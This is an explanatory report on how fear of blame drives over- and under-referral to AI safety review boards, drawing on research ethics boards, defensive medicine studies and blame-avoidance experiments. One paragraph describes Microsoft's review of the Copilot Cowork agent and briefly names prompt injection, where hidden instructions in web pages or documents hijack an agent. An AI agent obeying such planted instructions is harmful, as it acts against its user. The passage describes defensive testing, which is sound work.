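# Defensive referral and review bottlenecks in AI safety boards: evidence from research ethics boards and defensive medicine

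## What central review boards do and how cases reach them

Many organisations do not let the people doing risky work decide alone whether it goes ahead. A university researcher who wants to test a drug on volunteers needs approval from an ethics committee. A software company may require its engineers to submit certain artificial intelligence (AI) products to a safety team before releasing them to customers. The committee and the safety team are central reviewers, meaning that they are separate from the people doing the work and must decide certain cases before those cases can go ahead. Sending a case to a central reviewer instead of deciding it locally is called a referral.

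A central review board hears about nearly all its cases from other people, whose own worries affect what they refer. An engineer who fears blame for a harmful product has a reason to refer anything with even a slight risk, while one who has promised a launch in two weeks has a reason to refer nothing. If too many cases arrive, the reviewers fall behind and a dangerous case waits in the queue among trivial ones. With too few referrals, the reviewers may never see the dangerous case.

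### One case from start to finish

Engineers at a hypothetical company are building a tool that sorts hospital patients' appointment requests by urgency. During testing, one engineer notices that the tool ranks patients who write in poor English below patients who describe the same symptoms fluently.

The engineer could adjust the tool and carry on without telling anyone outside the team, or refer the case to the company's safety board. The team could also cut the ranking feature, or relabel the tool as a scheduling aid, so that the company's review rules no longer cover it. Both are forms of avoidance, which means dropping, reshaping or withholding a case so that it does not come under review or create liability. Cutting the feature might be the right decision on the merits, but the board never learns of avoided cases, so they are hard to count from outside.

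When an engineer refers a case, someone usually triages it first, which means sorting cases by how much review they need. The case then waits until a reviewer has time for it, and often waits again while the team produces test results the reviewer found missing. Meanwhile, the engineers can stop work or keep building something the board may later tell them to change. How long this takes depends partly on the case itself, but also on how many other cases have been referred and how many reviewers there are.

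The review ends in approval, a demand for changes, or refusal. Ethics committees in the United States have the same three powers under the Common Rule, the regulation that federal agencies share on research with human subjects. A committee that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). For the appointment tool, the most likely result is approval with changes, such as new tests on messages from non-native speakers and a nurse to check every low ranking.

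One referral can put several items in the committee's queue over the life of a project. Under the same regulation, researchers who want to change an approved study must report the change and wait for the committee to agree, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to the subjects. Riskier studies generally go back to the committee at least once a year.

### Three levels of review for research on people

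In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects. Congress made such boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men, some with syphilis, and left the infected men without penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. The country now has about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Before approving a study, the board must find that the study keeps risks to a minimum, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that subjects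 are chosen fairly, and that they will give informed consent where the rules require it.

The Common Rule sorts studies by risk because full committee review of every study would be slow and usually unnecessary. Its main standard is "minimal risk", which means that harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in a routine physical or psychological examination.

Exempt research falls outside the ordinary review requirements. One example in the regulation is a study in which adults solve puzzles under various noise conditions, provided that they agree beforehand and that the study meets a further condition, such as recording the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone. Federal guidance that GAO cites advises institutions not to let researchers decide that their own studies are exempt, so a second person usually gets involved, and even an exempt study can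 generate a short referral.

Expedited review is for minimal-risk studies of certain listed kinds, and for minor changes to studies that already have approval. The list in HHS (1998) includes drawing up to 550 millilitres of blood in eight weeks, no more than twice a week, from healthy adults who are not pregnant and weigh at least 110 pounds (50 kilograms). The board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can review such a study without a meeting. They can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full committee can reject it, so a reviewer who wants to do so has to refer the study to the committee.

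Full-board review requires a meeting attended by a majority of the board's members, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* (Parker, 2016) gives an example of a study that needs this review: a trial of a drug that requires an investigational new drug application, which a sponsor files with the US Food and Drug Administration before testing an experimental drug on people.

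### Doctors who refer to protect themselves

Doctors face a choice much like the engineer's, although medicine has no single board that must review difficult patients. Defensive medicine means tests, referrals, admissions or refusals of care that a doctor chooses to reduce legal risk. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, takes a slightly looser definition from the former Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. That definition covers care that doctors order or avoid "primarily (but not solely)" from concern about malpractice liability. Ordering extra care for this reason is assurance behaviour, while turning away risky patients or procedures is the medical form of avoidance. Unnecessary referral to other specialties and hospitals is among the most common assurance behaviours in *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine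 among physicians*, a review that pools earlier studies.

A doctor's referral, like an escalation, passes a decision to someone else. A family doctor who sees a breast lump that is almost certainly harmless can reassure the patient or send her to a specialist clinic. Referring her gives the judgement to someone with more expertise and leaves a record that the doctor took the lump seriously, but it also uses an appointment that another patient might need. Ordering a scan or a night in hospital has much the same effect, because it also uses shared capacity and part of the responsibility then rests on the scan result or the ward's observations. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024), a review of interview studies, includes a British doctor who described referring some patients to the breast clinic with "a sort of medico-legal fear behind the scene", because reassuring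 a woman who turned up with cancer six months later would not look good in court.

A referral of this kind is defensive, meaning that the referrer makes it mainly for protection from blame and not because review is likely to improve the outcome. Defensive referrals are hard to measure because the definition depends on motive. Lorenc and colleagues found that clinicians place most defensive decisions in a grey area, where one doctor may see defensiveness and another may see proper caution. Motive is also a poor guide to results. Katz describes an emergency doctor who sent home a man with back pain and an infected leg, and learned a year later, when he was sued, that he had missed an abscess near the spine. The man was left paralysed and later died. Six years after the first case, the same doctor saw a somewhat similar patient, with no risk factors for a spinal infection, and ordered an MRI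 scan almost entirely from fear of another lawsuit. The scan probably did a great deal of good, because it showed an abscess and the patient recovered well after surgery.

### Too many referrals and too few

Over-referral is sending up cases that don't need central review, and under-referral is failing to send up cases that do. Both depend on people's referral thresholds, meaning the probability of harm above which they send a case up. Nobody writes this number down, but a person who refers at the first hint of trouble has a lower threshold than one who waits for clear evidence.

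To illustrate the effect of moving the threshold with invented numbers, suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes in a year. Of these, 900 have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, 90 have a 2% chance and 10 have a 20% chance. On average, 4.7 of the changes will cause serious harm, and nobody knows in advance which.

| Referral threshold | Changes referred | Harmful changes expected among them |
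|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.8 |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 4.7 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% adds 90 referrals and nearly doubles the number of harmful changes that reach the board. Lowering it again adds 900 referrals and brings less than one more harmful change to the board. The second reduction might still be worthwhile if the harm were terrible and there were plenty of reviewers. With a small board, the extra 900 referrals could reduce safety overall by taking time away from the 100 that matter most.

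Whether a case needed review depends on what the referrer could know at the time and what a reviewer could have added, so the share of referred cases that turned out harmless does not settle whether people referred too much. At the 1% threshold, about 96 of the 100 referred changes would have done no harm, but a 2% chance of serious injury may well justify review. Some over-referral is still clear. Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, notes that minimal-risk studies have sometimes gone before a full committee, partly because reviewers found the rules "vague and difficult" to apply.

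### AI review boards and their two kinds of case

An AI review board is any internal or governmental body that reviews an AI model, product or use before release. It may be called a safety board, a sensitive-uses team or a responsible AI office. Federal regulation gives an IRB its veto, whereas a company's internal board generally has whatever authority the company's policy and executives give it.

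These boards see two very different kinds of case. The first is the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A developer releases only a few of these a year, and everyone in the company knows when one is coming. A sensible policy makes review automatic, so nobody has to decide whether to refer the release. But a tester who gets an odd result still has to decide whether to raise it.

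Product features and customer uses arrive in the thousands. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also lists more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", a category for products that could seriously affect people's life opportunities, safety or rights. At this volume, somebody has to pick out the cases that need close attention, often early in development and from a short description. The evidence on defensive referral therefore applies mostly to this second stream of product features and customer uses.

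One of the Sensitive Use cases was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office tasks for a user. It qualified for review because it acts on its own within the user's account. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's in-house attackers, the AI Red Team, identified the main dangers, including instructions that an outsider hides in a web page or document to hijack the agent. The developers then tested for these dangers and added safeguards. Cowork now asks before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft opened it to a limited programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Microsoft chose this case study itself, so it shows what a successful review can look like but not how often reviewers send a product back.

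### Why research ethics and medicine are the places to look

Researchers have had decades to study both fields. IRBs have operated under federal law since 1974, and the term "defensive medicine" has appeared in the medical literature since the late 1960s, according to *Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals*, a study of nurses in Türkiye. In both fields, someone can be blamed for not referring a case. A doctor who reassures a patient instead of referring them may end up in court. A researcher who skips ethics review cannot get it afterwards, and Parker points out that the results are then unfit for a peer-reviewed journal or a regulatory filing. Institutions also have reason to be cautious, because federal regulators have punished some of them for lapses.

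Medical referral and IRB review each resemble a different part of the AI case. Doctors can choose whether to refer a case, as engineers often can, but the specialist who receives it cannot veto a product. An IRB can veto a study and has a queue, but submission is largely compulsory, so most of the discretion concerns the level of review a study gets. Comparisons with IRBs are also limited because prevented injuries are much harder to count than months of delay. GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had never assessed how well IRB review protects study participants, partly because there was no validated way to measure it.

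This raises three questions for an AI review board. Which cases do people refer, and which do they withhold? How does the resulting caseload affect waiting times and the quality of review? Which rules, protections and kinds of staffing help the board catch dangerous cases instead of losing them among harmless ones?

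## Why fear of blame leads people to refer too much or too little

An engineer deciding whether to refer a case to a safety board faces different consequences from the company. The company pays for the board's time and for any harm its products cause. The engineer faces paperwork and delay after a referral, and blame if colleagues later trace a missed harm to a decision not to refer. A small model with invented numbers can show when the two would choose differently.

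### The company's threshold and the engineer's

Let p be the probability that a product change will cause serious harm, d the probability that the board would catch the problem, L the loss if the harm happens, and C the cost of a review, including the delay. On average a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so the company gains from a referral when

p × d × L > C

Suppose a review costs 10, serious harm costs 5,000 and the board catches 80% of harmful changes. The company then gains from reviewing a change if the probability p that it would cause serious harm is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

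The engineer has a personal cost of referring, k. If the change does cause harm, other people will blame the engineer heavily for not having referred it, and usually less if they did refer it. "Blame" here covers anything the engineer would suffer, from an awkward meeting to dismissal. The engineer gains from a referral when

p × (blame if not referred − blame if referred) > k

Suppose that if a project goes wrong, having referred it cuts the engineer's blame by 2,000 units. For an engineer with no deadline, a referral means half an hour with a form, a burden of 1 unit. That engineer will refer anything with more than a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of going wrong. A colleague whose launch would slip, a burden of 20 units, will refer only above 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of burden to blame avoided, so the engineer's units don't have to match the company's.

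Both engineers make mistakes from the company's point of view. When a change has a 0.1% chance of harm, a review would prevent an expected loss of 4 and cost 10. The first engineer refers it anyway, because the form costs the engineer 1 and removes 2 of expected blame. When a change has a 0.5% chance of harm, a review would prevent an expected loss of 20 and still cost 10. The second engineer doesn't refer it, because a referral would remove only 10 of expected blame and cause a delay that costs the engineer 20. The two engineers fear blame equally, but a company that employs both will have over-referral and under-referral at once.

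The board's skill, d, has only a small effect on the engineer's decision. A board that catches the problem prevents both the harm and the blame, but if referring the case is enough to clear the engineer, they avoid blame whether or not the board catches it. Suppose the reviewers are so overworked that they catch only 20% of harmful changes. The company's threshold rises to 1%, because a review now achieves less with the same resources, while the first engineer still refers everything above 0.05%.

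### Why a missed harm attracts more blame than a needless referral

When a harm is missed, someone identifiable is hurt at a known time, and an investigator can usually find out who decided not to refer the case. A needless referral takes up a reviewer's morning and delays several other teams slightly, but none of them could tell which referral caused the delay. In the example, the engineer with no deadline bears a burden of 1, while most of the burden of 10 falls on other people.

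Credit for good decisions doesn't offset the risk of blame for bad ones. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports that when Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials data on the performance of public services, the officials assigned more responsibility to public managers only when the results were poor. If managers treat their staff the same way, an engineer who correctly settles a hundred small cases without referring them to the board can expect little credit.

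Knowing the outcome also distorts how people assign blame. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable after it has happened, so a 0.1% risk that an engineer sensibly let pass may look to an inquiry like an obvious danger. A related error, outcome bias, is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports something very like outcome bias in a laboratory experiment in Zurich. Students played in groups of four. One player chose between a fair split of 20 points, with 5 for each player, and an unfair split that gave 9 points each to that player and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. One of those two could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. In one version, the first player could instead let a computerised die choose, and everyone knew it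 would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Players who used the die had all made the same decision, but they lost an average of 2.98 points when it picked the unfair split and 0.56 when it picked the fair one.

These pressures all push towards referring, but a written warning can also make things worse for the people who handle it. If a manager overrules an engineer's warning and the harm then happens, the document is proof that the company knew. Suppose the manager would face blame of 500 for an accident that nobody foresaw and 1,500 for one that somebody had foreseen in writing. Having the case on record then adds 1,000 to the manager's blame if the harm happens, so the manager doesn't gain from the record however likely the harm is. Such a manager may suggest that the engineer raise the matter in conversation instead, or quietly drop the feature. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini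 and Decarolis, uses its title phrase both for officials who take a different decision because they fear personal loss and for those who do nothing for the same reason.

### Passing the decision to someone else

Weaver's list of strategies for politicians includes "passing the buck" and limiting the agenda, which means keeping an awkward issue from coming up for decision. In a company, defensive referral corresponds to passing the buck, and avoidance corresponds to limiting the agenda. Weaver also observed that politicians who fear blame will give up discretion even when using it could win them credit.

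They don't give up every decision, though. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) describes how the US Congress uses commissions as cover for unpopular choices. Commissions on closing military bases worked well, partly because Congress had to accept or reject each list as a whole. But Congress has refused to give commissions similar power over taxes and pensions, because legislators care about the outcome and fear a recommendation they couldn't block. If engineers behave similarly, they will readily refer decisions they are happy to give up and keep the ones their project depends on. In that case, k should include the loss of control as well as the delay.

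In *The Blame Game*, Hood sorts blame avoidance in public organisations into three kinds: spin, the way an organisation divides up responsibility, and the routines its staff follow. A safety board can be an example of the second, and a mandatory checklist of the third. Boerbaitz, in a review of the book, objects that the motive is very hard to establish. An agency head who hands a decision to an advisory board may want cover or may want better decisions, but will claim to want better decisions either way. Hood answers that the motive doesn't always matter, since the same board can deflect blame and improve the agency's work. The emergency doctor's MRI scan, for example, was both defensive and useful.

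Hood also argues that blame can be useful because it helps to establish who is responsible. The model partly supports this. If referring did not change the blame an engineer faced, the term in brackets would be zero, and an engineer who cared only about personal consequences would never refer anything. The model leaves out that engineers usually care about the people their products affect, but a company that abolished blame would be relying on that concern alone.

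### Evidence that people pass on decisions to escape blame

In Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment, the first player could choose a split or pass the choice to a second player, who had the same financial interest and no extra knowledge, so delegating brought in no expertise. When nobody could punish, 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when one of the people who lost out from the unfair split could punish. First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment, while those who delegated and then saw the second player choose it lost 1.31. The second player lost 3.96 in that case. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

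A reviewer can attract blame even with no power to improve the result. In Oexl and Grossman's (2013) *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits, so delegating ruled out a fair one. First players who delegated still lost less to punishment than those who made the selfish choice themselves. This corresponds to the extreme case in which an engineer gains protection from a board with a d of zero.

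These players were dividing small sums of money, and their choices had no safety consequences. An engineer who refers a case is usually asking someone to check a product, whereas the players were mostly trying to get an unfair result without being punished for it. The experiments show that people will delegate purely to escape punishment, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to companies.

Surveys can cover decisions in real workplaces, but they depend on people admitting to self-protection. In *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if the manager thought one option was best for the organisation but chose another for self-protection. They asked managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The 950 who replied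 reported an average of 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more.

The managers received the invitation through their superiors, who could choose not to pass it on. Artinger and colleagues suspect that superiors who expected embarrassing answers withheld it, in which case the true figure would be higher than the reported one. But managers with a grievance about defensive decisions may have been more eager to reply.

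Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated errors as something to learn from instead of first looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and it can't show that blame caused the decisions, since each manager reported both. A later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence on cause. It presented scenarios to 315 managers and found that defensive decisions increased when people didn't feel safe admitting mistakes (low psychological safety) and the leader also seemed inauthentic, but that an authentic leader made up for the lack of safety.

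Few of the German examples involve anything like a safety board. Across all the examples, 35% had a manager avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% had a manager giving way to a superior. One manager kept a senior colleague in the team to avoid a confrontation, and some of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. The survey is good evidence that self-protection is common in ordinary office decisions, but it doesn't measure how often managers protect themselves by referring decisions to others. It suggests that people can make defensive decisions without the threat of lawsuits, since most of these managers, unlike most doctors, didn't regard legal consequences as an important reason for theirs.

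### What happens when the penalty rises

A company worried about under-referral might punish people more severely for failing to refer. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how this can go wrong in the policing of money laundering. Banks report suspicious transactions to a government agency, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank that fails to report laundering faces a fine. If the fine is too large, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, so the agency gets more reports but learns less from them.

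Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to report more, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

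The two results are compatible if the Italian banks had been reporting too little to begin with. In the model, a heavier penalty improves matters until the referrer's threshold falls to the company's 0.25%, and makes them worse after that. The trouble is that people start from different places:

| Cut in blame from referring | Threshold of the engineer with no deadline (k = 1) | Threshold of the engineer facing a launch (k = 20) |
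|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 0.0125% | 0.25% |
| 40,000 | 0.0025% | 0.05% |

Quadrupling the penalty makes the engineer with a launch refer changes at exactly the company's threshold. But it also leads the other engineer, who already referred too much, to refer even changes with a one in 8,000 chance of harm. Since no single penalty suits both, the company would have to change how burdensome a referral is for each of them, or reduce the blame for a careful decision not to refer, as a safe harbour does.

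### Other reasons for heavy referral

A long queue of minor cases doesn't show that referrers are afraid of blame, because people also over-refer, or seem to, for other reasons. Asking people why they refer is not very reliable. In the German survey, lack of resources or information accounted for only 20% of the defensive decisions that managers described, yet 49% of the managers who suggested a remedy asked for more of one or the other. A better test is to change how much blame people face and see whether they refer differently. Steffel (2016), in *With great power, comes great responsibility*, describes experiments of this kind, in which people chose between options on behalf of someone else. They were less likely to delegate if the other person wouldn't learn who had chosen, or if they would remain officially responsible after delegating. A company could run a similar test by leaving some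 teams, picked at random, formally answerable for products they had referred.

Even there, fear of blame was only part of the reason people delegated. They delegated more often when choosing for someone else than for themselves, whether or not they were anonymous. Steffel attributes this to feeling responsible for another person's bad outcome. Some referrals that seem to come from fear of the boss may come from not wanting to feel responsible, which a company can't change by promising not to punish anyone.

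People who are unsure how risky a change is can make many referrals that turn out to be harmless, while still behaving as the company wants. Suppose a change has a one in ten chance of being a dangerous type, with a 2% chance of harm, and is otherwise a safer type with a 0.1% chance. The average risk is 0.29%. If the company's threshold is just below that, the engineer should refer the change, even though nine out of ten such changes will be the safer type. To distinguish this uncertainty from blame avoidance, the board could ask referrers for confidential risk estimates. Uncertain people should give estimates around or above the threshold, while defensive people will often refer cases they privately rate far below it.

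If engineers refer cases because they lack expertise, they should refer less after training, and they should care how much the reviewer knows. Steffel's participants generally preferred to delegate to an expert, but when all the options were unappealing, they delegated to anyone who could take responsibility, expert or not. *Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, found much the same with consumers, who handed over difficult choices whether or not the other person knew more. A company could test its engineers' motives by offering them a knowledgeable colleague with no authority to approve anything. Engineers who lack expertise should find the colleague useful, while those who want protection from blame will still go to the board.

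Unclear rules also explain some over-referral. For example, some minimal-risk studies went to a full ethics committee because reviewers found the regulations vague. If confusion is the cause, people should refer mainly the categories that different readers interpret differently, and should stop once someone rewrites the rule with examples. But fear of blame could also explain a fall in referrals after a rewrite, because people can defend a decision by citing a clear rule if things go wrong. Changing the penalty while leaving the wording alone is a better test, since people who are only confused about what the rule covers have no reason to respond.

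Blame avoidance is hardest to distinguish from a reasonable wish for a second opinion, because someone who wants advice and someone who wants protection from blame may fill in the same form. If informal advice is available, the person who wants advice should be content with an unrecorded conversation and may change the design afterwards. The person who wants protection needs the record and may have decided already, like the managers Artinger and colleagues describe who hire consultants to back up a choice they have already made. If a company opened an unrecorded advice line and engineers used it but filed just as many formal referrals, most of them were probably not seeking advice through those referrals.

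## What studies of defensive medicine show about referral

Health researchers have spent decades trying to separate doctors' fear of blame from their honest doubts about a patient. Most have surveyed doctors, and the answers suggest that nearly all practise defensively. Researchers who looked at patients' records found smaller effects, with some signs that fear matters most where a careful doctor could reasonably make either decision.

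### What doctors report

In May 2003, Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 93% of the 824 respondents said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% reported assurance behaviour such as extra tests and referrals. In the previous three years, 42% had taken the more drastic step of restricting their practice, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue.

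Malpractice insurance was in turmoil at the time, and doctors with little confidence in their cover reported more defensive practice, so the figures might be lower in calmer conditions. But other surveys also found high percentages. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a US survey of neurosurgeons, 66% reported consulting other physicians solely for defensive purposes. In *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, 82.9% of 340 Egyptian doctors reported arranging unnecessary referrals, the most common assurance behaviour in that study.

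These percentages measure the share of doctors, not of decisions, so a doctor who made one needless referral in a career may count as much as one who makes them every day. The survey *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* asked 211 doctors how often they practised each defensive behaviour. While 84.4% reported at least one such behaviour "sometimes" or more often, most said they rarely or never requested a needless consultation or admission.

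| Behaviour | Never or rarely | Sometimes | Usually or always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering unnecessary tests | 40.7% | 39.8% | 19.5% |
| Referring patients to other departments or hospitals | 55.9% | 36.5% | 7.6% |
| Requesting unnecessary consultations | 71.6% | 20.8% | 7.6% |
| Admitting patients unnecessarily | 82.9% | 14.7% | 2.4% |

The Jordanian researchers classed referral elsewhere as avoidance, while Studdert and colleagues classed referral for a consultation as assurance. Both classifications make sense, because a doctor who asks a specialist for an opinion still looks after the patient, but one who sends a troublesome patient to another hospital may never see them again.

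There are other reasons to think that surveys overstate the effect of lawsuits. Many doctors want laws that make malpractice suits harder to bring, which gives them a reason to say that lawsuits distort care. Katz found obvious bias among writers on all sides of the issue, and reports that 57% of studies of defensive medicine rely on surveys of doctors. Doctors' answers also vary little with their actual risk of being sued. In the five states with the highest malpractice risk, 68% reported defensive practice, compared with 64% in the five states with the lowest. Doctors in low-risk states may misjudge their risk, or the answers may mostly reflect a general dislike of the legal system.

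Doctors can also mistake fear of harming a patient for fear of a lawsuit. When Isbell and colleagues asked emergency clinicians in Massachusetts about their fears of making a mistake, fear of harming a patient scored 4.40 out of 6 and fear of a lawsuit scored 3.40, according to Radiology Business' *Emergency referrers shown to care more about pursuing patient wellbeing*. The same scan relieves both fears, so a doctor who calls it defensive might have ordered it anyway. Doctors can also underreport defensive care, since they may not like to admit giving care that a patient didn't need.

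Surveys that ask about particular patients give lower and perhaps more believable numbers. *Medical liability concerns drive hospital admission decisions* (Gallegos, 2011) describes a survey at two inner-city emergency departments, where 11% of doctors named legal concerns as a main reason for admitting patients with a possible heart attack or related emergency. The wording of the question still matters a lot. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), doctors said they would not have admitted the patient in 29% of cases if it were acceptable to miss 1% to 2% of such emergencies. That figure covers more than legal fear, because an agreed miss rate, which is in effect a written referral threshold, also protects a doctor's reputation and perhaps their conscience.

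Daniels and Marneffe (2023), in *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, showed 85 Belgian gynaecologists and orthopaedists four videos of consultations. To vary only the apparent risk of a lawsuit, they kept the patient and symptoms the same but showed some doctors a patient who asked neutral questions and others a patient who demanded guarantees and questioned the doctor's experience. Doctors were 17 percentage points more likely to choose medically unnecessary treatment or tests when they perceived a high risk of a lawsuit than when they perceived a low one.

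This is better evidence of cause than a survey, although the doctors only said what they would do. They also rated the critical patients as much more anxious than the neutral ones (4.99 versus 3.21 on a seven-point scale), so some may have added a test to calm a worried patient rather than to protect themselves.

### Matching doctors' fears to their patients' records

Researchers can avoid relying on doctors' accounts of their own behaviour by using a survey only to measure malpractice fear, then looking up what each doctor did. An early study that did this, led by David Katz of the University of Iowa (not the author of the review above), covered 33 emergency doctors and 1,134 patients at two teaching hospitals. Relias Media's *Malpractice fears may make ED docs defensive* reports that doctors who scored higher on fear were more likely to admit and test patients with chest pain or other heart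 symptoms, including patients at low risk.

In a 2013 national study, Carrier and colleagues matched doctors' stated worries about malpractice with the Medicare claims of elderly patients who had come in with new chest pain, headache or lower back pain. Patients of the more worried doctors had more diagnostic tests and more referrals to the emergency department, according to I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013). This held whether or not the state had passed common reforms to limit malpractice suits. The study is especially relevant to safety boards because it measured referrals directly.

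Later results are mixed. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, linked 392,676 emergency visits in Massachusetts to survey answers from the 691 clinicians who handled them. They compared the number of patients each clinician admitted with the number expected given the patients' ages and conditions. Fear of malpractice had no detectable relationship with the difference (coefficient 0.003). Only the scale measuring willingness to take risks in life generally predicted admissions, and it did so weakly (−0.09).

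Most of those patients had Medicaid or commercial insurance. The same group found a clearer pattern in 421,301 visits by Medicare patients, whose average age was 72.6. Smulowitz, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department for Medicare Patients*, report that clinicians with lower risk tolerance consistently admitted more patients, especially for conditions that often lead to admission. Older patients may present more borderline decisions, which would give a clinician's temperament more influence.

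None of these studies can show that fear of lawsuits causes referrals. A cautious person may both worry about lawsuits and admit more patients, with neither causing the other, and the 2024 result on general risk-taking fits that explanation. If temperament explains much of the variation between doctors, removing the threat of a lawsuit would change referrals less than these comparisons suggest. The surveys for both Massachusetts studies also took place in 2020, after most of the visits, so some clinicians' attitudes may have changed. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* found no link between how well primary care doctors tolerated uncertainty and how often their patients saw specialists, after adjusting for patients' risk factors.

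### Fainting, appendicitis and the local risk of a lawsuit

Another way to study blame is to compare places and years in which doctors faced more or less of it. Quinn, Chung and colleagues (2020) did this for syncope (fainting) in *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*. Most fainting is harmless, but 1% to 2% of cases are associated with something serious, so whether to admit the patient is often a matter of judgement.

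Quinn and colleagues started with 519,724 emergency visits for syncope (fainting) between 2008 and 2017 in a large insurer's records. They excluded patients who had another major condition, such as heart disease or stroke, and those who stayed in hospital for more than three days, which left 234,750 lower-risk visits. Hospitals admitted 18.8% of these patients, counting observation stays as admissions, although most guidelines advise against admitting low-risk patients.

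They then matched each visit to the number of paid malpractice claims per 100,000 residents in that state and year. Their statistical model compared each state only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between states, such as wealth or local medical habits, could not produce the result. For each extra paid claim per 100,000 people, the admission rate was 6.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 4.65 to 8.75), an increase of about a third on the overall rate of 18.8%. One extra claim is a large change, though, because the average was only 2.55 per 100,000. Quinn and colleagues estimated that the additional admissions cost about $102 million within this group of patients.

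As a check, the study ran the same model on appendicitis. A surgeon who finds acute appendicitis has little to decide, so fear of a lawsuit shouldn't affect whether the patient is admitted. The estimated effect was close to zero, at 0.09 points. The contrast suggests that blame mainly affects discretionary cases. That fits the threshold model, in which more blame adds only the cases just below a person's old threshold.

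The appendicitis result is weaker support than it looks. It is based on only 2,029 patients, and its confidence interval, −6.61 to 6.79, just includes the 6.7 found for fainting. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 6.6 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 13.6. The data therefore suggest a real difference but do not quite establish one.

A precise estimate of zero effect for appendicitis would count against an error that affected all admissions, such as a change in how hospitals recorded them, but it would not rule out other influences on discretionary admissions, such as the number of free beds or the spread of new guidelines. Admissions for fainting fell over the decade as experts published better advice on who could safely go home. Quinn and colleagues describe adjusting for state, age and sex but not for national trends from year to year. If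 paid claims were also falling, the estimated effect of reduced fear of lawsuits would include some of the effect of better advice.

They also judged risk afterwards from billing records, without the heart tracings that doctors use, so some "lower-risk" patients may have looked worrying in person. Medical Economics (2024) reports on 2.1 million emergency visits in the Veterans Affairs system, where patients whose doctors admitted more people were more likely to leave hospital within 24 hours but no less likely to die. The extra admissions seem to have prevented few deaths, though nobody showed that doctors made them out of fear of blame.

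### How doctors change after an accusation

Doctors usually get little warning of a malpractice claim. In Florida, the report arrived on average five quarters after the patient's injury. *How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) uses this unpredictable timing to compare accused emergency doctors with similar unaccused colleagues, before and after the accusation.

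Accused doctors then treated 9% fewer patients, and the cost of treating each one rose 5%, with more laboratory tests and scans. The same doctors seem to have practiced both avoidance and assurance. They reacted about as strongly when the claim was dropped as when the insurer paid. The reaction also extended beyond the type of patient in the complaint, so a doctor accused over a pregnant patient treated everyone more intensively. If the accusations had only taught doctors to correct a specific mistake, the change should have been concentrated among similar patients.

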